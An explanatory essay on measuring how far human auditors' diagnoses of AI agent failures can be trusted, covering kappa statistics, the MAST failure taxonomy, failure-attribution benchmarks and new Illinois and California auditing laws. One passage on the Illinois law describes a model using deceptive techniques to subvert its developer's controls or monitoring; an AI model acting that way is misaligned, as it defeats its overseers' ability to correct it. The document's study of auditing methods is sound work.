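# How far human auditors' diagnoses of AI failures can be trusted, and whether they hold across architectures

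## What a diagnosis of an AI failure is and how its reliability is measured

AI auditing means examining an AI system to find out whether it fails and, if so, why. Auditors may work inside or outside the company that built the system, and they include both professional evaluators and the expert annotators who label failures for research. A diagnosis is an auditor's claim about what caused a failure. Engineers use diagnoses to decide whether to retrain a model, rewrite a tool, or change only the instructions. Lawmakers in two American states have also recently given legal weight to auditors' findings.

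How much to trust a diagnosis depends on agreement and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Agreement is how often auditors working independently give the same diagnosis. Accuracy is how often a diagnosis matches the true cause, in cases where that cause is known.

### One failed run, four tasks

Suppose a shop handles refund requests with an AI agent, a language model that calls software tools in a loop until it finishes a task. The shop refunds anything a customer returns within 30 days of delivery. On 20 April a customer asks for a refund. The agent queries the order database and gets the delivery date "03/04/2026". The database puts the day first, so the parcel arrived on 3 April, 17 days earlier. The agent reads the date as 4 March, counts 47 days and refuses the refund.

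The shop now asks an auditor to look at the run, and that request could mean any of four tasks.

Detection is noticing that the run failed. This isn't trivial, because the refusal is fluent, it cites the right policy, and its arithmetic is correct for the date the agent used. An auditor who doesn't know when the parcel actually arrived would probably miss the failure.

Location, which researchers call failure attribution, means identifying the component or step responsible for a failed run. The two candidates here are the database's reply, with its ambiguous date, and the agent's next message, where the figure of 47 days first appears.

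Classification means assigning the failure to a type from a list. The list might be fine-grained ("misread a tool result", "ignored an instruction") or have only two entries, "model at fault" and "environment at fault". The environment is everything around the model, including its tools and data.

To explain a failure is to say why it happened. One auditor might write that the tool's description never gives the date format, so the model falls back on the American order. Another might write that the shop's instructions push the model so hard towards refusal that it would have turned the customer down whatever the date. Both auditors could name the same step and tick the same type, yet their explanations predict different results. Changing the date to "3 April 2026" would get the customer her refund if the first auditor is right, but if the second is right, she would still be refused and the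 shop would have spent money fixing the wrong thing.

Only the last three tasks involve diagnosis, and an auditor can do well at one and badly at another. A report that "auditors agreed 80% of the time" therefore means little unless the reader knows which task they were given.

### What an auditor can see

From the outputs alone, the auditor of the refund run sees little more than a polite refusal. A trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run, is far more useful. In this run, it shows "03/04/2026" on one line and "47 days" a line or two later, so anyone who does the subtraction can spot the misread date.

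Many models also write step-by-step text before they answer, known as reasoning text or chain of thought. If that text contains "delivered 4 March", the auditor has found the step where the error appears. The explanation is still uncertain, because the model generates its reasoning text the same way it generates all other text, and the computation behind the refusal may not have run as the text describes. To examine that computation, an auditor needs the model's internals, meaning its numerical activations and weights. With these and a good deal of skill, the auditor could try to establish whether the model had already encoded the month as March when it processed the date, before it wrote anything.

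What there is to look at also depends on how the system is built, and "architecture" has two senses here.

Model architecture is how the network computes. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores a representation of each earlier piece of text and, for every new piece, computes how much weight to give each of the earlier ones. This mechanism is called attention. A state-space model instead compresses everything it has processed into a state of fixed size, which it updates as it reads. An auditor who has learned to trace the refusal back to the digits of the date by following attention can't do so in a pure state-space model, because it has no attention weights. The auditor has to work out what information about the date remains in the state.

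System architecture is how models, tools and memory connect into a working whole. The refund agent is one model with one tool. The shop could put the same model into a multi-agent system, in which several language-model agents divide a task and exchange messages. One agent looks up the order and passes on "delivered 4 March", and a second agent applies the 30-day rule. The second agent makes no mistake, but the customer complains about its message. The model architecture is the same in both versions, but in the second the auditor has to look for the error in the first agent's message, which the customer never saw.

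An "unfamiliar architecture" may be a new kind of network or a familiar network in new surroundings. There is no obvious reason to expect that an auditor who can still diagnose failures after one of these changes could also do so after the other.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, uses a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high to show that measurements can be consistent but wrong.

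Auditors can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a firm trains two auditors from the same manual, which includes a rule that seems sensible: if no tool call returned an error message, the model is at fault. The firm then gives them a hundred cases in which an AI refused a refund because the database returned another customer's order without an error message. Both auditors follow the rule and wrongly blame the model in all hundred cases. The firm couldn't detect the mistake from their answers, and adding a third auditor trained from the same manual would only make the diagnosis look more reliable.

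In Stanford AIMS Lab's terms, reliability checks detect random error and miss systematic error. Random slips, such as a tired auditor misreading a line, average out as more auditors look at the same case, but an error that the auditors share does not. The chapter's example is language models that grade other models' answers and tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Two such judges can share this bias and therefore agree with each other. The chapter's advice is to check judges against cases that humans have already labelled. This does not solve the problem for human auditors, because people with the same training may have written the labels. A better check would use failures whose causes are known independently.

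Agreement between two auditors limits how high their average accuracy can be. If each failure has one right label, two auditors who disagree about it cannot both be right. Say they agree on 70 failures out of 100. At best, both are right on those 70 and one is right on each of the other 30, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. In general, the limit is (1 + agreement)/2. Agreement guarantees little accuracy, however. With two labels to choose from, exactly one auditor is right on each of the 30 disputed failures, but both could be wrong on the other 70, which would make their average accuracy 15%. Low agreement is therefore evidence of a problem, but high agreement is compatible with almost any average accuracy.

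### Cohen's kappa, worked through

Raw agreement has a second weakness: two people who label at random will also agree some of the time, and if one label is much commoner than the other they will agree most of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Stanford AIMS Lab defines as the share of the non-chance agreement that two raters actually achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

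Here $p_o$ is the proportion of cases on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own actual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose two auditors sort 100 failures into "model at fault" and "environment at fault". They both blame the model in 50 cases and both blame the environment in 20. The other 30 split evenly: in 15 the first auditor blames the model and the second the environment, and in 15 it is the other way round. Agreement is $p_o = 0.70$. Each auditor has used "model at fault" 65 times and "environment at fault" 35 times, so by chance they would coincide on the model in 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 of cases and on the environment in 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, which makes $p_e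 = 0.545$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} = \frac{0.155}{0.455} \approx 0.34.$$

The auditors got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a good deal less impressive than "70%".

If nearly every failure in another batch of 100 looks like the model's fault, the two auditors might both blame the model in 85 cases, both blame the environment in 1, and split 7 times in each direction. Agreement would rise to 0.86. But each auditor would blame the model in 92 cases, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa would fall to about 0.05.

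| Batch | Both blame the model | Both blame the environment | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50 | 20 | 15 + 15 | 0.70 | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| Skewed | 85 | 1 | 7 + 7 | 0.86 | 0.853 | 0.05 |

The second result is partly fair to the auditors. At least one of them suspected the environment in 15 cases, and they agreed on only one of those, so anyone who needs to find environment faults has reason to worry. But kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose two auditors are each right 90% of the time, whichever kind of fault they face, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 of the time. On a batch with equal numbers of model and environment faults, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64. On a batch where 95% of the faults are the model's, the auditors are just as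 accurate and still agree 0.82 of the time, but chance agreement is about 0.76 and kappa falls to about 0.25. This effect alone can make a comparison of kappas from two studies badly misleading, so it helps a lot when researchers publish the full table of counts with the coefficient.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa measures it among any number of raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters on each case. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and can count two labels as a smaller disagreement the closer they are. This is useful when the labels have an order, such as the step number at which a run went wrong.

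Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually calling a value between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". Two biostatisticians, Richard Landis and Gary Koch, proposed these labels in 1977 as rough benchmarks and acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Agreement between the two imaginary auditors above would be "substantial" on the even batch and "fair" on the lopsided one. Whether 0.64 is good enough depends on how someone plans to use the diagnosis, which the labels don't take into account.

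Pooling cases from different architectures can also hide disagreement that is specific to one of them. Stanford AIMS Lab separates a rater's general severity, which affects every system equally, from an effect specific to a particular rater judging a particular system. Two auditors might agree on runs from a familiar single-agent design but disagree on runs from a new multi-agent one. If most of the cases come from the familiar design, the overall agreement coefficient will still look high. Agreement has to be computed separately for each kind of system to show whether it holds across them.

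### Who audits, and what now rests on their findings

AI auditing is a young field. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations working in or near it, but only 56 of the 152 people who answered its survey had ever taken part in an audit. It distinguished first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by outsiders with no contract with the company. Among other things, it recommended a formal system for evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors. Four years later, states have begun to pass laws that provide for auditors, but progress on evaluating them has been slower.

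Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first American law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty a year later. From then on, any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations must retain an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may hold a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. (The 2022 scan would have called this a second-party audit.)

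Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's main job is to judge whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. This is a different task from explaining why a model failed. The engrossed bill requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The clause sets no test, so a firm could satisfy it without anyone ever having compared one of its diagnoses with a known cause. Latham & Watkins expects qualified candidates to be scarce at first, since financial auditors may not know AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have run a formal audit.

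Under the Illinois scheme, a developer may need to diagnose a failure before it knows whether to report it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The engrossed bill requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, so reporting mostly depends on detection. But one kind of qualifying incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. To identify such an incident, the developer must determine whether the model deceived it or just malfunctioned, which is a question about cause.

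California has concentrated on regulating auditors. AB 1405, chaptered on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with the state's AI rules without registering. The statute gave the state until the same date to set up the registry, but Governor Gavin Newsom moved that deadline forward to 1 December 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Registration is mostly paperwork and involves no examination, though there are firm rules on independence. An auditor supplies contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds,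 a description of its services and a standard operating procedure, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

A companion law, SB 813, adds a voluntary upper tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria are due by 1 May 2027 and could still require candidates to diagnose an AI failure. Neither law requires a company to have an audit. But if someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence, according to Mondaq.

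In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Evaluators inside a laboratory may have better access to traces and internals than those who read published documents. That access improves their evidence, but not necessarily how well they interpret it. Newsom's executive order asked for advice on making a similar arrangement compulsory, with verification organisations on site at every large developer. The recommendations that followed on 18 November, which the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

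The same recommendations include the closest thing so far to a check on auditors' ability. The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, had told a California Senate hearing the month before that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, which can decide whether to keep working with them. These are still proposals, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

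## The case that trained auditors with shared definitions can be relied on

Licensing auditors only makes sense if people can learn to diagnose AI failures and someone can test whether they have. The most optimistic view is that both are possible and fairly cheap. On this view, auditors disagree mostly because their categories are vague. If they practise together with a shared codebook (a written list of failure types with definitions and rules for telling them apart), most of the disagreement should go away.

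Vague definitions could lead auditors to classify a failure differently even when they agree on what happened. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, based on recorded runs. Suppose two auditors use it to classify a run of the two-agent version of the refund system, in which the first agent misreads the delivery date and passes it on. MAST includes "fail to ask for clarification", for agents that carry on with unclear data, and "no or incomplete verification", for systems that skip a check on their results. The first auditor chooses "fail to ask for clarification", thinking the agent should have asked which date format the database uses. The second thinks an agent can't fail to ask about an ambiguity it never noticed, and blames the missing check. Adding one sentence to the definition, saying that unclear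 data counts whether or not the agent noticed the ambiguity, would settle the disagreement.

There is decent evidence that the wording of categories matters this much. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), researchers gave a fixed panel of language models the same prompts and changed only the list of failure types. With a hand-written list of 20 categories, the panel's labels agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.516. With 29 categories that the researchers' own method had generated, kappa was 0.682. The annotators were the same both times, so the gain came from the list. (They were also language models, and people may depend less on the exact wording.)

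Human annotators also disagree when definitions are unclear. Three of them labelled 536 cases for *Repair or Resample?* (2026), and their kappa was only 0.374 on the category where they agreed least. The researchers traced most of the disagreement to uncertainty about when an agent's progress counts as repeated or stalled, and wrote an explicit rule for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that rubrics name things two raters can both look for, such as whether every requested behaviour is present, because a label like "high quality" leaves each rater to apply their own standard.

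### How a calibration round works

A calibration round lets auditors find these gaps before the real labelling starts. The auditors independently label the same practice cases, then review every case they labelled differently and work out why. If one of them overlooked a line in the trace, the codebook doesn't need to change. If both saw the same events and the definition allowed either label, they rewrite the definition. Then they label again, ideally on new cases, because auditors who have already discussed a case may agree on it even if the definition is still unclear.

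In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven trained annotators coded a shared set of chatbot responses on 20 attributes, discussed their disagreements in a structured workshop, and then coded independently a second time. Three experts had coded the same items, so the researchers could measure how far each annotator moved towards the experts between rounds, as well as how closely the annotators agreed with each other. The comparison with the experts can expose a mistake that all the annotators share.

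In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators named the agent and step responsible for each failed run. Working alone, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. They were unanimous after discussion, but the procedure required unanimity before a label became final, so only the alpha values measure their agreement.

### How the MAST taxonomy was built

MAST is the best-known success of this method. Cemri and colleagues started without a list of failure types. Six people experienced with AI agents read more than 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, over 30 from each. Two of the systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent imitates a team of software engineers, AppWorld has a supervisor directing agents that each operate one everyday service such as email, and AG2 is a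 general framework for building agents that converse. The experts noted the failures they saw, compared each new note with earlier ones, and stopped when further traces produced nothing new. They then grouped their notes into a first list.

Each expert spent over 20 hours on the traces. That's a serious effort, but the traces average more than 15,000 lines. If the six experts had split 150 traces between them and spent 20 hours each, they would have had about 48 minutes per trace. Reading everything in that time would have meant reading about five lines a second, so they must have skimmed a lot of the text.

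Three annotators then tested the list. In the first round they independently labelled five traces, deciding for each failure type whether it had occurred in the run. Their average kappa was 0.24, a poor result for experienced people using a list drawn from the same pool of traces. They discussed their disagreements and revised the list, rewriting some definitions and adding, deleting, splitting or merging types, until they agreed on all five traces. They tested the revised list on five new traces, one from each system, and kappa was 0.92. A third round on another five gave 0.84. Resolving disagreements took about ten hours across all three rounds.

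Finally, they applied the finished list to two systems they had not used to build it. OpenManus worked on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and Magentic-One worked on general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark.

| Stage | Traces | Definitions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | First version | 0.24 |
| Round 2 | 5 new | Revised | 0.92 |
| Round 3 | 5 new | Final | 0.84 |
| Two unseen systems | New | Final, unchanged | 0.79 |

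The jump in agreement between the first two rounds is the strongest evidence for the optimistic view. The researchers used fresh traces each time, so the annotators weren't just remembering what they had settled. They also can't have become much better at understanding AI agents in ten hours of argument, so most of the initial disagreement must have been about what the words meant.

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether an annotator who had missed the arguments could use the list. They had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label traces and compared its labels with the experts' labels from the third round. Kappa was 0.58 when the model had only the definitions and 0.77 when it also had worked examples. With the examples, it matched the experts on 94% of decisions but missed 23% of the failures they had marked. So a newcomer could learn much of the experts' practice from the written material,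 but a lot of that came from the examples. The researchers then used this annotator to help build a public set of more than 1,600 labelled traces.

Larger studies have since reported similar figures. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts labelled 330 cases from medical multi-agent systems, with an average kappa of 0.76 across the failure types. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a procedure much like MAST's to agents that carry out whole research projects. Three experts labelled 50 runs using a list that grew to 45 failure patterns, revised the list, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. The paper describes a single sample of 50 runs, so the experts may have been relabelling cases they had already discussed, in which case the 0.85 would be weaker evidence of agreement.

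### What the MAST figures rest on

Most people quote a kappa of 0.88 for MAST. This is the mean of 0.92 and 0.84, so it appears to be based on ten traces.

Annotators make 14 decisions about each trace, so ten traces give more data than the number suggests, but still not much. In the third round, each pair of annotators could compare 70 decisions. Suppose they marked a failure as present in a fifth of them. Chance agreement would then be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and a typical pair would disagree on three or four of the 70 decisions at a kappa of 0.84, and on about two at 0.92. Each extra disagreement would lower kappa by roughly 0.045. On these assumptions, a 95% confidence interval around 0.84 would run from about 0.68 to 1, and the true uncertainty is probably larger, because 14 decisions about the same trace aren't independent. This uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast with 0.24,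 but it makes it hard to know whether the method produces good or excellent agreement, and whether 0.79 on the unseen systems is a real drop.

Later researchers have relied quite heavily on these numbers. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, uses MAST's categories and cites the kappa of 0.77 for MAST's language-model annotator as a reference point for its own labels, which showed 87.5% exact agreement. The two figures aren't comparable because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. In MAST's own test, a kappa of 0.77 corresponded to 94% raw agreement.

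A bigger worry is that the annotators helped write the definitions. They had spent hours hearing each other's reasoning, and some of what they learned may not have been written down. An auditor hired in Illinois would have only the written definitions. The language-model test partly addresses this, but a better test would use human outsiders. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a suitable design, though for a different labelling problem. Two coders who had no part in writing the codebook work from a frozen version with no other briefing. They discuss a pilot batch of nine documents and can get a faulty rule amended, but the main agreement figure excludes that batch. Each coder also relabels five documents blind, to measure their own consistency and so indicate how much agreement between coders is reasonable to expect.

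Discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons. If one annotator is senior or more stubborn, the others may learn to predict what that person will tick. Kappa on new traces would then rise just as it would if they all understood the failures better. Seeing someone else's answer may have a similar effect, and an audit in *MASIF* (2026) gives a hint of its size. Two annotators checked a sample from a collection of labelled traces, over half of which came from the MAST dataset. Of 73 existing failure labels, both annotators independently kept 64. They also found 21 unlabelled failures, but only five appeared on both annotators' lists. Some of the gap must be because new failures are harder to spot than ones already pointed out. Still, the gap means that auditors who review a colleague's report will tend to look much more reliable than auditors who start from an unlabelled trace.

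Revising a codebook can also raise agreement by making the codebook less informative. If auditors keep confusing two failure types, merging them removes the disagreement, but it also removes a distinction that an engineer may need. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) shows this trade-off. One of its authors labelled 100 failures by coding agents from written definitions, without seeing the labels an automatic rule had assigned. The human and the rule agreed at a kappa of 0.80 when the failures were grouped into three classes, and at 0.71 and 0.68 with finer groupings. All ten disagreements at the three-class level involved the same two classes, with the human always choosing one and the rule the other, which looks more like two readings of a definition than carelessness.

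MAST's annotators only had to decide whether a type of failure occurred somewhere in a run, not where it occurred. When three annotators marked individual steps for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three chose only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. A codebook also can't help annotators agree on failures it leaves out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a broader taxonomy drawn from published research and GitHub reports, places 63% of its GitHub failures in types that have no MAST counterpart.

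### Four experts with a written guideline

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. The researchers gave pairs of language-model agents puzzles that one agent could usually solve alone, but split the information so that neither had enough. The pairs did worse than a single agent with all the information. To find out why, the researchers checked four things in each conversation: whether every claim was traceable to information one of the agents had, whether either agent asked the other for a specific fact, whether they combined their information before the decisive claim, and whether the receiving agent reworked the answer before accepting it.

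A language model judge labelled all the conversations. To check its labels, four experts independently labelled 100 of the conversations, half successes and half failures, without knowing which models were involved, how they had scored or what the judge had decided. The experts used the same guideline, which contained definitions, common boundary cases, worked examples from real transcripts, and a reminder to judge each question separately.

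| Question | Fleiss' kappa, four experts | Cohen's kappa, lowest and highest pair | Judge against expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim traceable | 0.398 | 0.306–0.494 | 0.707 |
| Asked for a specific fact | 0.650 | 0.467–0.772 | 0.668 |
| Combined information | 0.694 | 0.608–0.832 | 0.725 |
| Reworked the answer | 0.567 | 0.368–0.696 | 0.508 |
| Mean | 0.577 | | |

These results are well below MAST's, even though the guideline contains most of what a good codebook should. No pair of experts scored above 0.494 on the first question, so a single outlying expert doesn't explain the low score there.

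Sun and colleagues blame the task, because in long transcripts, deciding whether the agents made anything up depends on how strictly the reader checks. In one of their examples, an agent helping to plan a route lists eight walls on a street map but puts six of them in the wrong place because it has swapped rows and columns. The list looks sensible, and the agents go on to check their route step by step, so an expert will only catch the mistake by comparing each pair of coordinates with the original grid. Missing one false claim among dozens is enough to flip the label. The definition here is already quite clear, so a clearer one wouldn't help much, but more time or software that checks the coordinates would.

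Defenders of the optimistic view can fairly reply that these experts never practised together. The study describes a labelling guideline but no round in which the experts compared answers and revised the definitions. A kappa of 0.4 before such a round could still rise to 0.8 after it, since MAST started at 0.24.

They can also reply that nobody has to rely on a single auditor. If the experts' mistakes on the first question were mostly random differences in strictness, pooling their votes would cancel many of them. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ raters when a single rater's reliability is $r$:

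$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With four raters and $r = 0.398$, the formula gives about 0.73. It is only approximate for yes-or-no votes, but the automated judge agreed better with the experts' majority (0.707) than the experts did with each other, and Sun and colleagues also attribute this to voting. Panels cost more, and they don't correct errors that all members share.

Calibration doesn't always work, though. Two annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) trained on one practice episode and then independently labelled 120 runs by customer-service agents on three yes-or-no questions, using a frozen guideline. They agreed so poorly on one question that they recalibrated and labelled all 120 runs again, but kappa was still only 0.306. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because both annotators said "yes" at least 69% of the time. Gwet's AC1, which is less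 sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.595. But the annotators still gave different answers on 31 of the 120 runs. One practice episode is very little training, so more might have helped, but it's also possible that no amount would have been enough for that question.

In the studies with high average agreement, agreement also varied with the type of failure. Fei and colleagues found that their experts agreed more easily when a failure left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the final report, than when they had to judge how well an agent had reflected on its own work. They treat the second kind of label as less certain throughout. In the medical study, the lowest kappa among the listed failure types, 0.65, was for reasoning distorted by deference to authority. Shared definitions seem to work best when the auditor can point to specific evidence in the record.

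### An earlier experiment with known faults

All these figures measure agreement between people, or between people and a model. Cemri and colleagues also acted on some of their diagnoses. They gave ChatDev a step that checks the program against the overall goal, and its success on a set of programming tasks improved by 15.6%. This is encouraging, but an extra check might help even if the diagnoses were wrong.

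Defenders can cite an experiment that predates current AI agents as evidence that structured training improves accuracy. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised to assess its own people's decisions. Their version has seven steps. A facilitator defines the setting and explains what the AI is trying to achieve. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the AI identifies what did happen, describes why, and writes down what they learned. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

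The researchers recruited 65 people who played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI, and randomly assigned them to either a group that used the review process or a control group. Everyone watched an AI lose a simplified StarCraft II game and saw the same diagram of its reasoning, showing the moves it had considered and the results it predicted. The diagram contained ten faults that the researchers had confirmed in advance, mostly by searching for predictions that broke the rules of the game. In one, the AI predicted that a player's base would regain health, which can't happen. The review group had to say what the AI had done, why, and what they would change, and had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another. They could also label the problems they found. The control group only had to describe what the AI had done, and could search the diagram in any order.

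| | Review group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The review group did better on all ten faults. People who report twice as many problems will usually find more real ones just by guessing more, but a smaller share of their reports should then be right. Here the share went up, though the statistical evidence for that increase is fairly weak (p = 0.046).

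The review group also spent more time on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from looking for longer. The researchers exaggerated some of the faults because people in the pilot study could hardly ever find them. Even so, in sessions of only two hours, the better group missed more than three quarters of the faults, and over 80% of its reports were wrong. The participants were gamers following a procedure for the first time, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well professional auditors would do.

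The experiment also tested only half of the optimistic view, because its participants had a shared procedure but no shared definitions. The researchers deliberately left "problem" undefined and told participants that anything they thought was a problem was one. Khanna and colleagues think a definition would probably have changed the success rates. MAST's annotators did have shared definitions, but there were no known faults to check their answers against.

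### The comparison with medicine and accident investigation

Defenders often reply that critics ask more of AI auditors than anyone asks of other professions. Doctors and accident investigators also rely on shared definitions and structured reviews, and people trust their findings without expecting them to agree every time. Khanna and colleagues note that medical teams, transport organisations and emergency services have adopted after-action reviews, and cite Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis of 61 studies, which found that such reviews have benefits.

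Psychiatry, probably the closest precedent, supports the claim that definitions can be improved. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association replaced the loose descriptions in its diagnostic manual with explicit criteria, largely because psychiatrists so often disagreed about the same patient. But for most disorders the new manual deliberately left out causes, so psychiatrists could agree that a patient met the criteria for depression without agreeing on why the patient was depressed.

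Many of MAST's categories are like this. "Step repetition" describes what an agent did, but the agent might repeat a step because it lost part of the conversation, because its instructions never told it when to stop, or because the model is bad at tracking its own progress. Cemri and colleagues warn that failures which look the same on the surface can have different root causes. In other branches of medicine, a doctor can often order a blood test or a biopsy to find the cause, and an air accident investigator can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. Auditors with a trace and a codebook can agree on what to call a failure, but they need other evidence to find its cause.

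## The case that one failure can have several correct diagnoses

One view is that experts often disagree because a failure has several causes that are equally correct to name. The one an auditor picks depends on what they think a correct run would have looked like. The optimistic view instead assumes that each failure has one cause, which better evidence would reveal.

In the two-agent version of the refund system, the customer would have got her money if either the first agent had read the delivery date correctly or the second had asked her when the parcel arrived. Two auditors can both be right about what happened and still blame different agents. An auditor who thinks agents should trust each other's messages will blame the first, while one who thinks an agent should confirm the facts before turning a customer away will blame the second.

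If many failures are like this, low agreement between auditors is less alarming. The limit on their average accuracy, (1 + agreement)/2, holds only if each failure has one right label. If each failure has two, two auditors could always disagree and both be right. But disagreement is one of the few warning signs of bad auditing, and it would be lost, since any careless auditor could defend a mistake as a different perspective. This view therefore needs evidence that the rival diagnoses are correct.

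### The single decisive error

Most research on failure attribution looks for one cause per failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) established this approach with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed attempts at questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 came from teams of agents that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each question.

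Zhang and colleagues label each run with its "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run as it would have gone if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. A mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

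Lawyers use a similar "but for" test, whose well-known weakness is that it can give several answers or none. In the refund run, the first agent's misreading passes the test. The second agent's failure to ask also passes if not asking counts as a mistake, which is what the two auditors disagree about. Zhang and colleagues accept that a run may contain several decisive errors and label only the earliest. This convention is reasonable, but it only determines which of the correct diagnoses to record.

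When two faults are each enough to make the run fail, the test identifies neither as decisive. Suppose the second agent also mistakes the 30-day rule for a 14-day rule. The parcel really arrived 17 days ago, so correcting the date alone still leads to a refusal. Correcting the rule alone does too, because the agent still counts 47 days. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that correcting one action makes all later actions correct as well. Taken literally, though, this assumption makes almost any early mistake decisive, even a trivial one, because correcting it also corrects everything that follows.

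Runs with two independent faults may be fairly common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When, in full, and it recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of them. They have not yet compared the model's labels with human ones.

Who&When's annotators also followed a looser rule than the formal definition. They had to blame the agent that made the most serious mistake, which might not be the earliest decisive one. The guideline allowed "some subjectivity", and annotators had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

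Three experts on AI agents divided the runs equally, and each labelled their own share and marked any label they doubted. They discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, then each checked a colleague's labels. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run in total. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, which measures their doubt but is weak evidence of how much they agreed. Only one expert labelled each run at first, so nobody knows how often a second expert working alone would have chosen the same step.

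### A different rule gives a different culprit

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, in April 2026. Its annotators also give each run one label, but they look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for checking facts misses it, the checker gets the blame, because the run could still have recovered until then.

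Suppose the shop adds a third agent to check dates before any refusal goes out, and this agent approves the refusal. The culprit is the agent that misread the date under Who&When's rule, but the checker under TraceElephant's. Each label is correct under its own rule. An engineer might well want to know both, since the shop could fix either agent.

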